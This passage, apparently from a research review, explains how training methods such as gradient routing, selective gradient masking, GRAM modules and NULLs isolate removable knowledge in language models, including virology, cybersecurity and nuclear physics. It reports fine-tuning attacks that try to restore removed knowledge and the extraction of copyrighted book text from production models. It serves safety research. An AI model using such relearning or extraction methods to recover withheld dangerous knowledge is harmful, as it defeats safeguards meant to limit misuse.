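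The other change is that the method switches off the reserved weights in the forward pass on text the developer has labelled as retain data, so the network has to work without them, as it will after they are deleted. Unlabelled text trains all the weights as usual. The following table gives the weights after one update from the same starting point, with each neuron's incoming weight first. It assumes the retain example is labelled.

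| Example and method | General neuron | Reserved neuron | Output after deleting reserved neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.40, 1.00 | 0.20, 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Forget, 2024 masks | 0.40, 1.08 | 0.40, 1.04 | 0.43 |
| Forget, weight masks | 0.40, 1.00 | 0.40, 1.04 | 0.40 |
| Retain, 2024 masks | 0.60, 1.08 | 0.40, 1.04 | 0.65 |
| Retain, weight masks | 0.70, 1.12 | 0.20, 1.00 | 0.78 |

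The 2024 procedure masked only some layers, so the others could still learn from forget data. Selective gradient masking instead reserves attention heads and feed-forward neurons in every layer, so nearly every weight belongs to either the forget side or the retain side.

The team compared several variants on the task of removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. The 2024 masks gave about the same trade-off as a simple data filter, but the model learned far more slowly with them, and its losses at the end of training were ones the filtered model had reached after 20 per cent of its training. Masking weights but letting both sides share some of them preserved more general knowledge but gave a worse trade-off overall.

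### Removing Spanish, and measuring what leaks

The first full test used a model with 64 million parameters, trained on children's stories in English and in Spanish translation, and aimed to remove the model's knowledge of Spanish. Two languages are easier to separate than two branches of biology, but the researchers know which language each text is in, so they can introduce as many labelling errors as they want.

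When 1 per cent of the Spanish text had no label, the method removed Spanish almost as well as a perfect filter and better than a filter that missed the same 1 per cent. It did worse than that filter on English, where its final loss was roughly what the filtered model had reached after 80 per cent of its training. Across most combinations of labelling errors, the method had a higher loss than filtering on both languages, which means it removed Spanish better but did worse on English. The gap in English was largest when the labels were good, and the advantage in removing Spanish was largest when the labels caught 40 to 80 per cent of the Spanish text. A developer with nearly perfect labels would therefore do better to filter, unless they also want a version of the model that includes the knowledge.

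The team also measured how much of the unlabelled Spanish ended up outside the reserved weights, which they call leakage. They trained ordinary models on all the English text plus varying amounts of Spanish and recorded the loss on Spanish for each amount. For any masked model, they could then look up how much Spanish an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss:

leakage = equivalent Spanish tokens in ordinary training ÷ unlabelled Spanish tokens in masked training

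In one run, 20 per cent of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so leakage was 965,000 ÷ 144,000,000, or 0.7 per cent. Filtering has 100 per cent leakage by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

For the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.5 and 2 per cent when up to 40 per cent of the Spanish text was unlabelled. The team trained four models, with 8, 18, 34 and 64 million parameters, and the larger ones leaked less at every level of missing labels. This is encouraging because larger models learn more from each example, so a filter's mistakes may matter more in them. But the larger models were also trained on more text, so the lower leakage could be due to their size, the additional labelled Spanish, or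 both. Steerling-8B is also more than a hundred times larger than the largest of these models.

The measurement may also understate leakage. Deleting weights can make a model assign extremely low probabilities to certain tokens, which raises the loss even if the model retains much of the knowledge. The researchers corrected for this in their main comparisons by fitting one adjustment per token after the deletion, but they left the correction out of the leakage measurements to keep the comparison between model sizes simple.

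### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

A more realistic test used a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. An automatic classifier assigned each article to a subject, and biology made up 3.7 per cent of the text. The reserved part of each layer consisted of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons. The test added no artificial labelling errors, because articles on other subjects already contain plenty of biology.

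The team compared the method with two filters. The weak filter removed biology articles, while the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. Both filtered models were given extra text from the remaining subjects so that they trained for as many steps as the others. The table gives the results as a compute penalty. A penalty of 38 per cent means an ordinary model would reach the same loss with 38 per cent less compute, and a negative penalty means it would need more.

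| Subject of the test text | Selective gradient masking | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General knowledge | 5–6% | −10% | −15% |

The goal is a high penalty on biology, where the differences between methods are larger than they appear. A 95 per cent penalty means the model performs as well on biology as ordinary training would with 5 per cent of the compute, and a 99 per cent penalty means it performs only as well as ordinary training would with 1 per cent. Masking removed more biology than either filter and did less harm to neighbouring subjects than the strict filter.

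However, masking harmed performance in those neighbouring subjects much more than the weak filter did. The team argues that some harm there is unavoidable, because a model that has never learned biology should be worse at medicine. They also point out that masking left less biology in the model than filtering did at any given loss on the other subjects. That is good evidence of a better trade-off, but a developer would still have to judge whether the additional removal is worth the additional damage. The same pattern appeared when they removed articles about the military instead of biology.

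They then tested relearning by fine-tuning each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until its loss on biology matched that of the ordinary model. The model treated with RMU needed 13 million biology tokens. The weakly filtered model needed 85 million, and the strictly filtered model and the masked model each needed 92 million. By this measure, deleting the reserved weights removed knowledge of biology about as thoroughly as leaving biology articles out of training.

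A model that is worse overall might also relearn more slowly, so the team repeated the test with filtered models whose training it stopped early, when their general knowledge was no better than the masked model's. The masked model then took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered one. Its biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests that the deletion had removed some of the knowledge only superficially, but the rest returned as slowly as in the filtered model.

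### Absorption, and why missing labels matter less

Filtering and routing use the same labels, so routing can remove more than filtering only if it also affects unlabelled examples. Cloud and colleagues propose that this happens through "absorption". In their account, labelled examples first create features of the topic in the reserved part of the network. Those features also become active on unlabelled examples and improve the network's predictions there. This leaves less error to correct, so the other weights learn less about the topic.

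In the two-neuron layer, suppose that labelled examples have raised the reserved neuron's contribution to 0.5. An unlabelled forget example then produces an output of 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, which is only 0.1 too low, so the general neuron's incoming weight rises by 0.05. A filtered model has no reserved neuron, so if the filter misses the same example, the output is 0.4 and the error is 0.6. The general neuron's weight then rises by 0.3, six times as much, because it is learning what the reserved neuron had already learned in the routed network.

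Absorption can also change how an update is divided between the reserved neurons and the others. The gradient on a neuron's outgoing weight is proportional to the neuron's activation. If the reserved neurons respond strongly to Spanish and the others respond weakly, most of each update from Spanish text goes to the reserved neurons, whether or not the text is labeled. Ward and colleagues use "absorption" only for this second effect and call the first one "inoculation".

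Results from DEMix, another modular design, support this account. Each DEMix layer has one expert module for retain data and another for forget data, and only one runs on any given text. Cloud and colleagues found that deleting the forget experts removed the knowledge only when every forget story had a label. Unlabelled stories ran through the retain experts alone, so what the forget experts had learned could not reduce errors on those stories. Gradient routing, by contrast, keeps the reserved neurons active on all unlabelled text.

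The selective gradient masking paper tested for the effect directly. It took a bilingual model trained with perfect labels, gave it new text without masks, and measured the size of the gradient relative to the size of the weights. Spanish text mainly updated the reserved weights, and English text mainly updated the others. The reserved weights also received much stronger updates from Spanish than from English.

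The remaining comparison fits the theory less well. The general weights received only slightly larger updates from English than from Spanish. Hardly any unlabelled Spanish leaked into them, though, which the size of the updates alone does not explain. The team suggests that the direction of the updates, which they did not measure, also matters. Ward and colleagues looked for the same separation in small reinforcement-learning experiments and did not find a strong one, so they describe their own evidence for absorption as weak.

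The evidence that routing tolerates missing labels is therefore stronger than the evidence for why it does. Roland and colleagues, who studied models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, also found that routing isolated a topic better than filtering when half the labels were missing. In most of these tests, however, the missing labels were a random sample, so every kind of forget text still appeared among the labelled examples. The reserved part of the model could learn features from those examples that also suited the unlabelled forget text.

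Real classifiers tend to miss particular kinds of text. Absorption should fail if the network represents the missed kind separately, as Fraser's transformer did with colour names and hexadecimal codes. The Wikipedia experiment is somewhat reassuring. The masked model and the weakly filtered model both trained on articles on medicine, whose biology was not a random sample of all biology, and the masked model still ended up with less biology knowledge.

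*Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* also says that the reserved part must be large enough to hold the knowledge. If it fills up, the other weights learn the rest. In the bilingual models, 64 neurons and one attention head per layer were enough to hold the Spanish of simple children's stories. Virology or cybersecurity might need far more, and the developer has to choose the size before training.

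### What the structure costs

Post-hoc unlearning can start from any finished model, but routing must happen during training, so mistakes in choosing topics or masks are expensive to correct. The forum post that accompanied the 2024 paper, also titled *Gradient Routing*, reports that removing knowledge without too much damage took careful tuning, and that some damage remained even then. A developer has to choose which tokens to route, how many neurons to reserve and how strongly to mask the others. The post says this tuning may be too expensive for larger models, and gives excessive loss of performance as the most likely reason the approach would fail.

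Selective gradient masking reduced that loss on general knowledge to 5 or 6 per cent of compute, though only in a model of 254 million parameters. For a developer who will release only the version without the knowledge, this is still worse than a good filter, which slightly improved general knowledge. The losses in neighbouring subjects are larger. Later methods aim for finer divisions, down to separate masks for individual sources of text.

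All the tests of selective gradient masking also measured the loss on text, because models this small cannot answer questions about dangerous subjects well enough for a useful test. A high loss on biology articles makes it likely that the model would fail such questions, but the team acknowledges that this is not proof. They also expect the model to be able to use the deleted knowledge again if someone supplies it in the prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues found with filtered models.

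Masking has another drawback for a developer who wants to keep two versions of the model, with and without the sensitive knowledge. The masked Wikipedia model was poor at biology even before the deletion, with a compute penalty of 85 per cent. Only the small reserved part had learned from the labelled biology articles, and it could not make full use of them. Much of the 99 per cent penalty after the deletion therefore reflects biology that the model had never learned well.

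The team got better results when it enlarged the reserved part to 256 neurons per layer and relaxed the masks so that biology text could update some of the shared weights, including the embeddings. The penalty on biology was 30 per cent before the deletion and 88 per cent after it, compared with 95 per cent for filtering. General knowledge was about as good as in the ordinary model. This version is more useful to a vaccine laboratory, but it leaves more biology knowledge in the model that everyone else receives.

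## Removable modules for dual-use knowledge, tested from 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues published gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) in July 2026. Most of the team works at the company AE Studio, and two members are at Anthropic. GRAM extends selective gradient masking to several subjects at once and is designed so that the model performs well with or without each one. One training run should produce a public model without any of the sensitive subjects, a model with virology for a vetted laboratory, and any other version the developer needs. Each should perform like a model trained separately on suitably filtered text.

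### What each batch of text updates

GRAM adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every feed-forward block of a transformer. Roland and colleagues call the original block the core. The outputs add up:

h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

E₁ is the core, E₂ to E_N are the modules, and each m is a switch set to 1 or 0. Mixture-of-experts models also divide their feed-forward blocks into parts, but they learn a router that picks the parts for each token. In GRAM, the label on a batch sets the switches during training, and the developer sets them afterwards. All weights outside the modules, including the embeddings and attention blocks, count as core weights.

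Every batch of general text updates the core. On some of these batches, the training program also switches on and updates one randomly chosen module. Without this step, the modules would never process general text during training, and switching one on later would disturb the model's general performance.

Each batch of virology text runs through the core and the virology module. Every such batch updates the module's weights, but only some update the core's. The other modules stay off and don't change.

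Three settings control the trade-off between isolation and performance. Auxiliary spread is the share of sensitive batches that also update the core weights. Raising it improves the foundation the module builds on, but leaves more knowledge of the subject in the model after the developer deletes the module. Core robustness is the share of general batches that run with a random module switched on. Raising it makes general performance vary less across configurations, but also makes the modules less specialised. The auxiliary factor is how often the program draws text on a sensitive subject, relative to that subject's natural share of the data. Because the total amount of training is fixed, extra virology text displaces general text.

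### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues score each model by how much of an ordinary training run would give the same loss. They train a baseline, which is an ordinary transformer, on all the text and record its loss on each subject about 100 times along the way. They then fit a curve to these points:

L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α)

Here s is the number of training steps, and A, s₀ and α are fitted constants. Inverting the curve gives the step at which the baseline reached a given loss. A model's compute ratio on a subject is the step that corresponds to the model's final loss, divided by the step that corresponds to the baseline's final loss.

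Suppose the baseline trains for 10,000 steps and its virology loss curve has A = 7.5, s₀ = 0 and α = 0.1. Its final loss is 7.5 × 10,000^(−0.1) = 2.99. Another model with its virology module deleted has a loss of 3.20. The baseline reached that loss at step (7.5/3.20)¹⁰, or about 5,000, so the compute ratio is 5,000/10,000 = 0.5. The compute penalty used for selective gradient masking is 1 minus this ratio.

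In this example, a modest difference in loss also corresponds to a large difference in compute. The gap of 0.21 means that the edited model typically gives the correct token about 19 per cent less probability than the baseline does. This is a real loss of knowledge, though "half the compute" can make it sound larger than it is.

The ratio probably overstates every finished model's performance slightly. The baseline's learning rate falls only in the last tenth of training, so its loss at the halfway point is higher than that of a baseline planned to stop there. This shouldn't affect comparisons between methods much, since they all share the same curve.

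The target ratio is 1 or more on general text and on subjects the developer keeps. Roland and colleagues give 0 as the ideal for a removed subject, but the score of a filtered model is a more useful target.

### Children's stories

The smallest test used two million machine-written children's stories, each labelled with one of 48 topics. Roland and colleagues took the first four topics in alphabetical order, including alien encounters and deadlines, and gave each a module. Stories on the other 44 topics formed the general text. The researchers trained one GRAM model with 26 million parameters and compared it with five filtered models, four trained with one of the chosen topics each and one trained with none.

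The table gives the average compute ratios. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to spread its predictions evenly over all tokens when it processes forget data. The adapters are small additions to a filtered model. For the last column, the team fine-tuned each model for 75 steps on 128 passages from each removed topic.

| Method | General text | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
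|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM comes within about 0.02 of filtering on every measure. MaxEnt looks acceptable before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning restores almost everything it had removed. Removing a story topic is a mild test, though. The filtered models scored 0.78 on topics they had never trained on, because most of what it takes to predict a children's story is the same whatever the topic.

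The difference is easier to see in the text the models wrote. One prompt began with a boy who wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound. With the alien module on, GRAM continued with a small glowing alien in the yard. With the module off, it wrote about tiny robots working in the fields, and the filtered model also wrote about a robot.

The team also used the stories to test the settings. With an auxiliary spread of 0, where labelled stories on the four topics never update the core weights, removed topics scored 0.69 and kept topics 0.88. With a spread of 1, where those stories always update the core weights, the scores rose to 0.89 and 1.04, and fine-tuning brought the removed topics back to 0.97. Setting core robustness to either extreme hurt general performance. At 0, general performance was 0.98 with every module off but 0.87 with one on. At 1, the model came to depend on having a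 module on, and general performance fell to 0.79 with every module off. Intermediate values gave about 0.93 whether a module was on or all were off.

In another series, the team increased the number of topics with modules from 4 to 20, while keeping their combined share of the training text at 20 per cent. General performance stayed at about 0.88, and performance on kept topics at about 0.9. Performance on removed topics rose from about 0.65 to 0.74 before fine-tuning, and from about 0.71 to 0.84 after it. Roland and colleagues conclude that the method works well with many modules, but with 20 topics a small fine-tuning attack closed most of the gap between removed and kept topics. They expected some deterioration because each topic had less text to train its module. There were no filtered models for comparison, so it isn't clear how much of the deterioration comes from GRAM.

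### Four real subjects at 800 million parameters

For a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained 800-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, code and general scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens on each of four sensitive subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a specialised or private codebase. They included the general papers so the models would learn the layout of scientific articles from core text. Otherwise, deleting a module might raise the loss on virology papers only because the model had never encountered that format.

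GRAM roughly matched filtering on general text and on both the kept and the removed subjects, with one training run instead of five. With the virology module on, GRAM's compute ratio on virology was about 0.98. Multiplying the module's output by a number rising from 0 to 1 steadily improved performance on the subject and left general performance unchanged. In a few sentences chosen as illustrations, deleting a module raised the loss mainly on specialist terms, such as "latency" in a sentence about a herpes virus.

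Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the general weights as frozen whenever the model trains on virology, but in the experiment the auxiliary spread was 0.5, so half of the virology batches updated those weights. The auxiliary factor was 3, so the program also drew virology text three times as often as its natural share. The general weights therefore learned from virology batches about one and a half times as often as in ordinary training. Deleting the module still removed about as much virology knowledge as filtering did, so keeping virology text away from the general weights can't be the whole explanation. The result fits the theory of absorption, in which an active module takes over most of the learning about its subject.

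To test relearning, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 512 passages of 1,024 tokens from each removed subject, about half a million tokens. They allowed up to 200 passes through this sample and recorded the best result. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did, while the MaxEnt models recovered to near the baseline's level. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) later reported similar evidence from publicly available models that had undergone unlearning for cybersecurity, where most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge. However, Roland and colleagues tested only one post-hoc method, and not the more resistant ones that Guo and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues developed.

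The experiment provides little evidence about neighbouring subjects, because a single score covers all the general text, 83 per cent of which is web pages. The labels were also simple, based on the source of the text. Only papers from a biomedical archive counted as virology, so any educational web page about viruses counted as general text for both GRAM and filtering. Like the earlier tests, this one measured loss, not the ability to answer questions or carry out tasks.

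### The scaling series

Roland and colleagues then trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They increased the general text with model size, from 1 billion to 99 billion tokens, or about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to use compute efficiently. At every size, the text on the four sensitive subjects amounted to 1 per cent of the general text.

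For both filtered models and GRAM, performance on general text and the kept subject stayed near the baseline at every size, while the compute ratio on removed subjects fell as the models grew. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models improve on every subject mainly by learning how language works, which they can do from any text, while larger models also learn the specifics of a subject, which requires text about it. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that Rathi and Radford found the same trend for filtering in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Two groups have therefore found that filtering removes more in larger models, but only Roland and colleagues have tested whether GRAM continues to match filtering as models grow.

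The series covers one configuration, in which the models kept virology and lost cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. The trend in removal is therefore an average over those three subjects. In their blog post, Roland and colleagues describe this trend as a result about removing virology, which doesn't match the paper's set-up.

There is also less evidence for the largest models. The team trained three models per method at each size up to 800 million parameters, but only one per method at 2 billion and at 5 billion. The chart has no error bars for those two sizes, which matter most for extrapolating to larger models.

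At 5 billion parameters, GRAM's score on the kept subject jumps above the trend, which Roland and colleagues trace to a change in their code. A large batch doesn't fit in memory, so the program processes it in pieces and adds up the gradients before updating the weights. In the smaller GRAM models, a simple version of this procedure weakened what the modules learned, so the team compensated by repeating the sensitive text three or four times as often. At 5 billion parameters, they used an improved procedure but kept the extra repetition, so the module learned more than they intended.

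They checked the explanation with single runs at 200 million parameters, without the extra repetition. The improved procedure raised GRAM's score on kept subjects from 0.75 to 1.11, while the score on removed subjects hardly changed, at 0.70 and 0.69. This makes the explanation credible and suggests that the anomaly doesn't distort the trend in removal. It also means that the 5-billion-parameter result isn't evidence that modules improve with size. At 200 million parameters, a detail of the code affected results more than the choice of method did in most comparisons, which matters to anyone trying to reproduce the work.

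The finding that larger models also resist relearning better needs more caution, because the attack used the same half a million tokens at every size while the amount of text on each subject grew about a hundredfold.

| Parameters | Training text per sensitive subject | Attack as a share of that text |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 2.4 million tokens | 22% |
| 800 million | 40 million tokens | 1.3% |
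| 5 billion | 249 million tokens | 0.2% |

An attacker who has a fifth of the missing text should recover much more than one who has a five-hundredth of it, whatever the method. Roland and colleagues say they expected the trend for this reason. Anthropic goes further and says that bypassing the protection takes relatively more resources in larger models. The experiment fixed the size of the attack and measured how much it recovered, so it doesn't show how the amount of fine-tuning needed for a full recovery grows. *DETER* (2026), a later paper on making models resistant to fine-tuning, measures that amount directly, as Rathi and Radford did. It tunes the attacker's learning rate and counts how much fine-tuning a filtered model needs to match an unfiltered one. No such measurement exists for GRAM. The comparison between GRAM and filtering at any one size is still fair, because both faced the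 same attack.

The compute ratio also doesn't show that larger models remain better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. Suppose that deleting a module raises a small model's loss on cybersecurity from 3.5 to 3.6 and a large model's from 2.5 to 2.8. The large model's loss rises more, but it is still far below the small model's loss before the deletion. Roland and colleagues acknowledge this in their post. "Removal improves with scale" means that the deletion takes away a growing share of what the subject's own text would have taught. The risk of misuse depends on what the model can still do, so a larger model with the module deleted may be more dangerous than a smaller one with everything left in.

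### Adapters on a filtered model

The paper's own experiments include a strong challenge to GRAM from low-rank adapters (LoRA). An adapter adds the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A, to a weight matrix W, so the model computes with W + BA. Fine-tuning changes only B and A, which hold far fewer numbers than W. Roland and colleagues trained a model on general text alone, froze it, and trained one adapter for each sensitive subject on an equal mixture of that subject and general text. They gave each adapter as many parameters as a GRAM module and kept the total compute the same.

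In the main test at 800 million parameters, the adapters did about as well as GRAM on general text, kept subjects, removed subjects and relearning. Their results also stayed close to those of filtering across the scaling series. An abstract for an earlier version, which tested models of up to 2 billion parameters, said GRAM preserved capabilities better than LoRA. In the July paper, Roland and colleagues no longer make that claim for the main setting.

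A further experiment, at 100 million parameters, tested the effect of the module's shape separately from the effect of how it was trained. The team trained GRAM with adapters as its modules, and also attached GRAM-style modules to a frozen, filtered model. The shape made little difference. The important difference between the two methods is whether the sensitive text enters during the main training run or after it.

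If the developer trains the adapters after the main run, removing one leaves exactly the filtered model, whose weights were never updated on labelled virology text. GRAM's core weights are updated on many virology batches, so the case for its safety depends on experiments showing that those weights retained little of the subject. A developer using adapters can also decide later how large each one should be, or retrain a bad one, without changing the base model. But adapters don't help if the finished model has already learned the subject, so the developer still has to label the sensitive text and keep it out of the main run from the start.

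GRAM has its clearest advantage when labels are missing. At 400 million parameters, the team removed the labels from half the training text. Filtering and adapters had to treat the unlabelled half as general text. GRAM kept every module on for unlabelled batches and let those batches update all the weights. With all four modules deleted, it scored 0.60 on the sensitive subjects, compared with 0.85 for the other two methods. On general text it scored 0.96, slightly below filtering's 0.99.

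This is a large difference, but the team removed the labels at random and reports results only with every module off. To get good isolation, the team had shrunk each module from 10 per cent of the width of an ordinary feed-forward block to 1.25 per cent. A vetted laboratory would need to know how well such a small module performs when it is on.

The methods also differ when a user needs several subjects at once. With all four GRAM modules on, the model performed as well on virology as with the virology module alone, even though training had never switched on more than one module at a time. With all four adapters on, performance fell in every category. Roland and colleagues don't know why GRAM's modules combine so much better. If every combination works, one training run gives sixteen configurations, but the researchers compared only the virology module alone with all four modules together.

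A developer might get around this problem by training a separate adapter for each combination. At the proportions used in the 800-million-parameter experiment, training adapters for all fifteen combinations would take about 3.2 billion tokens, or a fifth of the main run. That is feasible for four subjects, but the number of combinations doubles with each added subject, so GRAM's advantage would grow quickly if its modules continued to combine well.

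Adapters may also work less well for subjects with more text. Roland and colleagues say their experiment suited adapters because each subject had little text and the models trained on it only once. Earlier studies suggest that low-rank adapters lack the capacity to learn from text on the scale of pretraining. Nobody has yet compared the two methods under those conditions.

A developer with a few sensitive subjects and reliable labels therefore has little reason to choose GRAM. Filtering the main run and adding adapters gives the same control, and makes it simpler to argue that the knowledge is gone. The main reason to build modules in from the start is imperfect labels. That is a good reason, because anyone who trains on web text has them, but the evidence comes from one experiment at a modest model size.

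### Use outside the laboratory

When Anthropic described the research in July 2026, GRAM had not been applied to any of its production models, and the company added that "we're not sure it ever will be". Roland and colleagues expect adopting it to take significant engineering effort and add complexity that leading developers may prefer to avoid. They have not tested it with post-training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, and they accept that perhaps no method can cleanly separate a dangerous capability from closely related useful ones.

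No deployment has been reported since. In Anthropic's 27 July statement on open-weight models, chief executive Dario Amodei cited the work as an example of methods that may be promising for making such models safer. A developer could delete the sensitive modules before releasing the weights and keep the full model on its own servers. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), from Thinking Machines, a company that releases open-weight models, treats it as an open research question whether developers can reduce dangerous specialised knowledge by selecting the training data or by intervening afterwards.

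*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) objects that controlling access through separate components requires the developer to distribute extra weights securely to vetted users, which becomes impractical as models and the number of access levels grow. It also argues that withholding some of the weights undermines the purpose of an open release. These objections apply to adapters as much as to GRAM, but they matter less for a company that runs the model itself and only has to turn modules on or off for each customer.

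Newer work tests whether developers can add removable parts to an already trained model. Ward and colleagues route gradients into adapters on pretrained models, and by October 2026 they had done so in a 32-billion-parameter model, though their aim was to contain bad behaviour learned during the fine-tuning itself. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries to move hazardous knowledge that a mixture-of-experts model already has. It freezes the attention blocks, embeddings and other shared weights, then lets hazardous text update only a designated group of experts. It switches that group off for general text, which is meant to make the hazardous knowledge in the original experts decay. The frozen weights keep whatever they already hold, so the method's success depends on how much of the hazardous knowledge is in the experts to begin with.

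## Natively unlearnable models: a separate switch for each of six million sources

GRAM's modules suit a developer with a few sensitive subjects, but many removal requests concern a single document. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for unlearning, gives the example of a private person who appears in one Wikipedia article and wants a model to forget that article. Authors may also want their books removed. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports getting thousands of near-verbatim words of the first Harry Potter book out of every production model tested, including one stretch of 9,070 words from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

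Nobody knows during training which documents people will later ask to remove, so every document would need its own module. At 100 neurons each, six million documents would take 600 million neurons in every layer. Each module would also have only one document to learn from.

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) avoid this in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* by giving the documents overlapping sets of neurons. They used this design, which they call NULLs, to build a one-billion-parameter model with a separate switch for each of about six million Wikipedia articles.

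### Removing a source and removing a subject

Unlike GRAM, which removes subjects, NULLs removes sources. Removing a source means getting the model that training without it would have produced. If the source is an article on the French Revolution, the model should still be able to produce the date the Bastille fell, because that date appears in thousands of other texts.

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, distinguish removing a source from removing a subject by the retrained model that each should match. Removing a source, which they call "untraining", should match a model trained without the forget data. Removing a subject, which they call "unlearning", should match a model trained without any of the training data on the same subject as the forget data. They class privacy requests as untraining and the removal of dangerous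 knowledge as unlearning. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, instead reserve "machine unlearning" for the removal of specified data and call the removal of dangerous abilities "capability suppression".

### Memorization sinks

NULLs grew out of work on memorisation. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) describes image classifiers in which some neurons are always active and others only for particular training images. Switching off the image-specific neurons cut accuracy on mislabelled photographs from 99 to 3 per cent, with little effect on correctly labelled ones. Mislabelled photographs are an easy case, because a network can learn their labels only by memorising them.

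*Memorization Sinks* (2025), by the three researchers who later built NULLs, trained a 344-million-parameter model on 20,000 children's stories shown once each and 100 shown 128 times each. One method of finding the neurons responsible for memorisation after training worked well on random strings of tokens but poorly on stories, because memorised stories seem to depend on the same neurons as the model's general ability to write.

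They also tried a form of gradient routing, in which the repeated stories updated one group of neurons and all other stories updated another. General performance suffered. Deleting the memorising neurons also did more damage the longer the model had trained, because the other neurons had adapted to them. Selective gradient masking, published five months later, counters this adaptation by changing the forward pass.

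Their own method masks neurons instead of gradients. In each feed-forward block, 70 per cent of the neurons are shared and run on every text. The rest form a pool of "sinks". Each story is assigned a fixed 30 per cent of the pool, which runs whenever that story appears. After training, the developer deletes the whole pool. Deleting it raised the loss on the repeated stories from nearly zero to about two thirds of the loss in a model that had never memorised them.

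In larger models, with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, deleting the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the losses on repeated and new stories. The removal was therefore incomplete, and some of the memorised text probably remained in the shared neurons. The method also depends on recognising repeated texts. It still worked when 10 per cent of the repetitions had the wrong identifier, but much less well when 50 per cent did.

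### Six million masks over 8,000 neurons

NULLs keeps the pool of sinks and lets the developer switch off one source at a time, whereas deleting the whole pool removes everything the model has memorised. In the Wikipedia model, each feed-forward block has 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks. A pseudo-random number generator, seeded with an article's title, picks the article's 100 sinks, so the program can recreate the selection without storing it. When the model processes the article, only those 100 sinks and the 500 shared neurons are active. The other sinks output zero and receive no gradient, so training needs no extra penalty.

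Each of an article's 100 sinks has a chance of 100 in 8,000 of also belonging to another given article, so two articles have on average

100 × 100/8,000 = 1.25

sinks in common. Even the article with the largest chance overlap, out of six million, should share only about 10. Each sink serves about 75,000 articles, so no neuron belongs to one article. Only the combination does, and there are more than 10²³⁰ possible combinations. Because the choice is random, two articles on the same virus have no more sinks in common than any other pair. To remove an article, the developer stops using its mask.

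### Why a fact from one article settles in its sinks

The separation depends on the shared neurons forgetting faster than the sinks. Suppose a fact appears in only one article, and the model trains on that article seven times. Each time, both the shared neurons and the article's sinks are updated. Between repetitions, all the other articles update the shared neurons and may overwrite what they learned, but only one article in 80 updates any given sink. If the shared neurons keep a tenth of what they learned from one repetition to the next, and every update erases the same fraction of what remains, the sinks keep 0.1^(1/80), or about 97 per cent.

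A contribution of 1 means that the model has fully learned the fact. This example assumes that each reading closes half of the remaining error, split equally between the two groups. After the first reading, each group contributes 0.25. By the second, the shared neurons' contribution has fallen to 0.025 and the sinks' only to 0.24. The remaining error is 0.73, so each group gains another 0.18, but the shared neurons again lose most of their gain. The table gives the contributions just after the seventh reading, including cases where the fact also appears in other articles, spaced evenly through the training data.

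| Articles containing the fact | Shared neurons | Sinks of each article |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.13 |

When 100 articles contain the fact, the shared neurons are trained on it again before they lose much of it, so little error is left for the sinks to correct. Absorption in gradient routing works in a similar way, but this method requires only the identity of each article, not its topic.

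The argument depends on the retention rate in this example, which is invented. About 75,000 other articles still update each sink between two readings, and strong enough combined interference from them would erase the fact from the sinks too.

### The Wikipedia experiment

Ghosal and colleagues trained the model on Wikipedia for seven passes, or about 32 billion tokens. They used GPT-5 to turn factual sentences into fill-in-the-blank questions with plausible wrong answers, and scored the model by its truth ratio:

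truth ratio = P(right answer)^(1/n) ÷ average of P(wrong answer)^(1/n)

P is the probability the model assigns to an answer, and n is the number of tokens in that answer. Taking the nth root of P keeps longer answers from being at a disadvantage. Suppose all the answers have two tokens, the right one has a probability of 0.09, and two wrong ones have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.04. The square roots are 0.3 for the right answer and 0.1 and 0.2 for the wrong ones, which average 0.15, so the ratio is 0.3 ÷ 0.15 = 2. The researchers count a fact as known if the ratio is above 1. The measure comes from *TOFU*, where Maini and colleagues define it as the inverse, so a low value there indicates a known fact.

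The researchers tested 200 facts that appeared in several articles and 200 that appeared in only one. They asked each question once with the source article's own mask and once with the article switched off, which means using the mask of the most similar other article. Switching off the article hardly changed the truth ratios for the shared facts, but most of the ratios for the article-specific facts fell to nearly zero.

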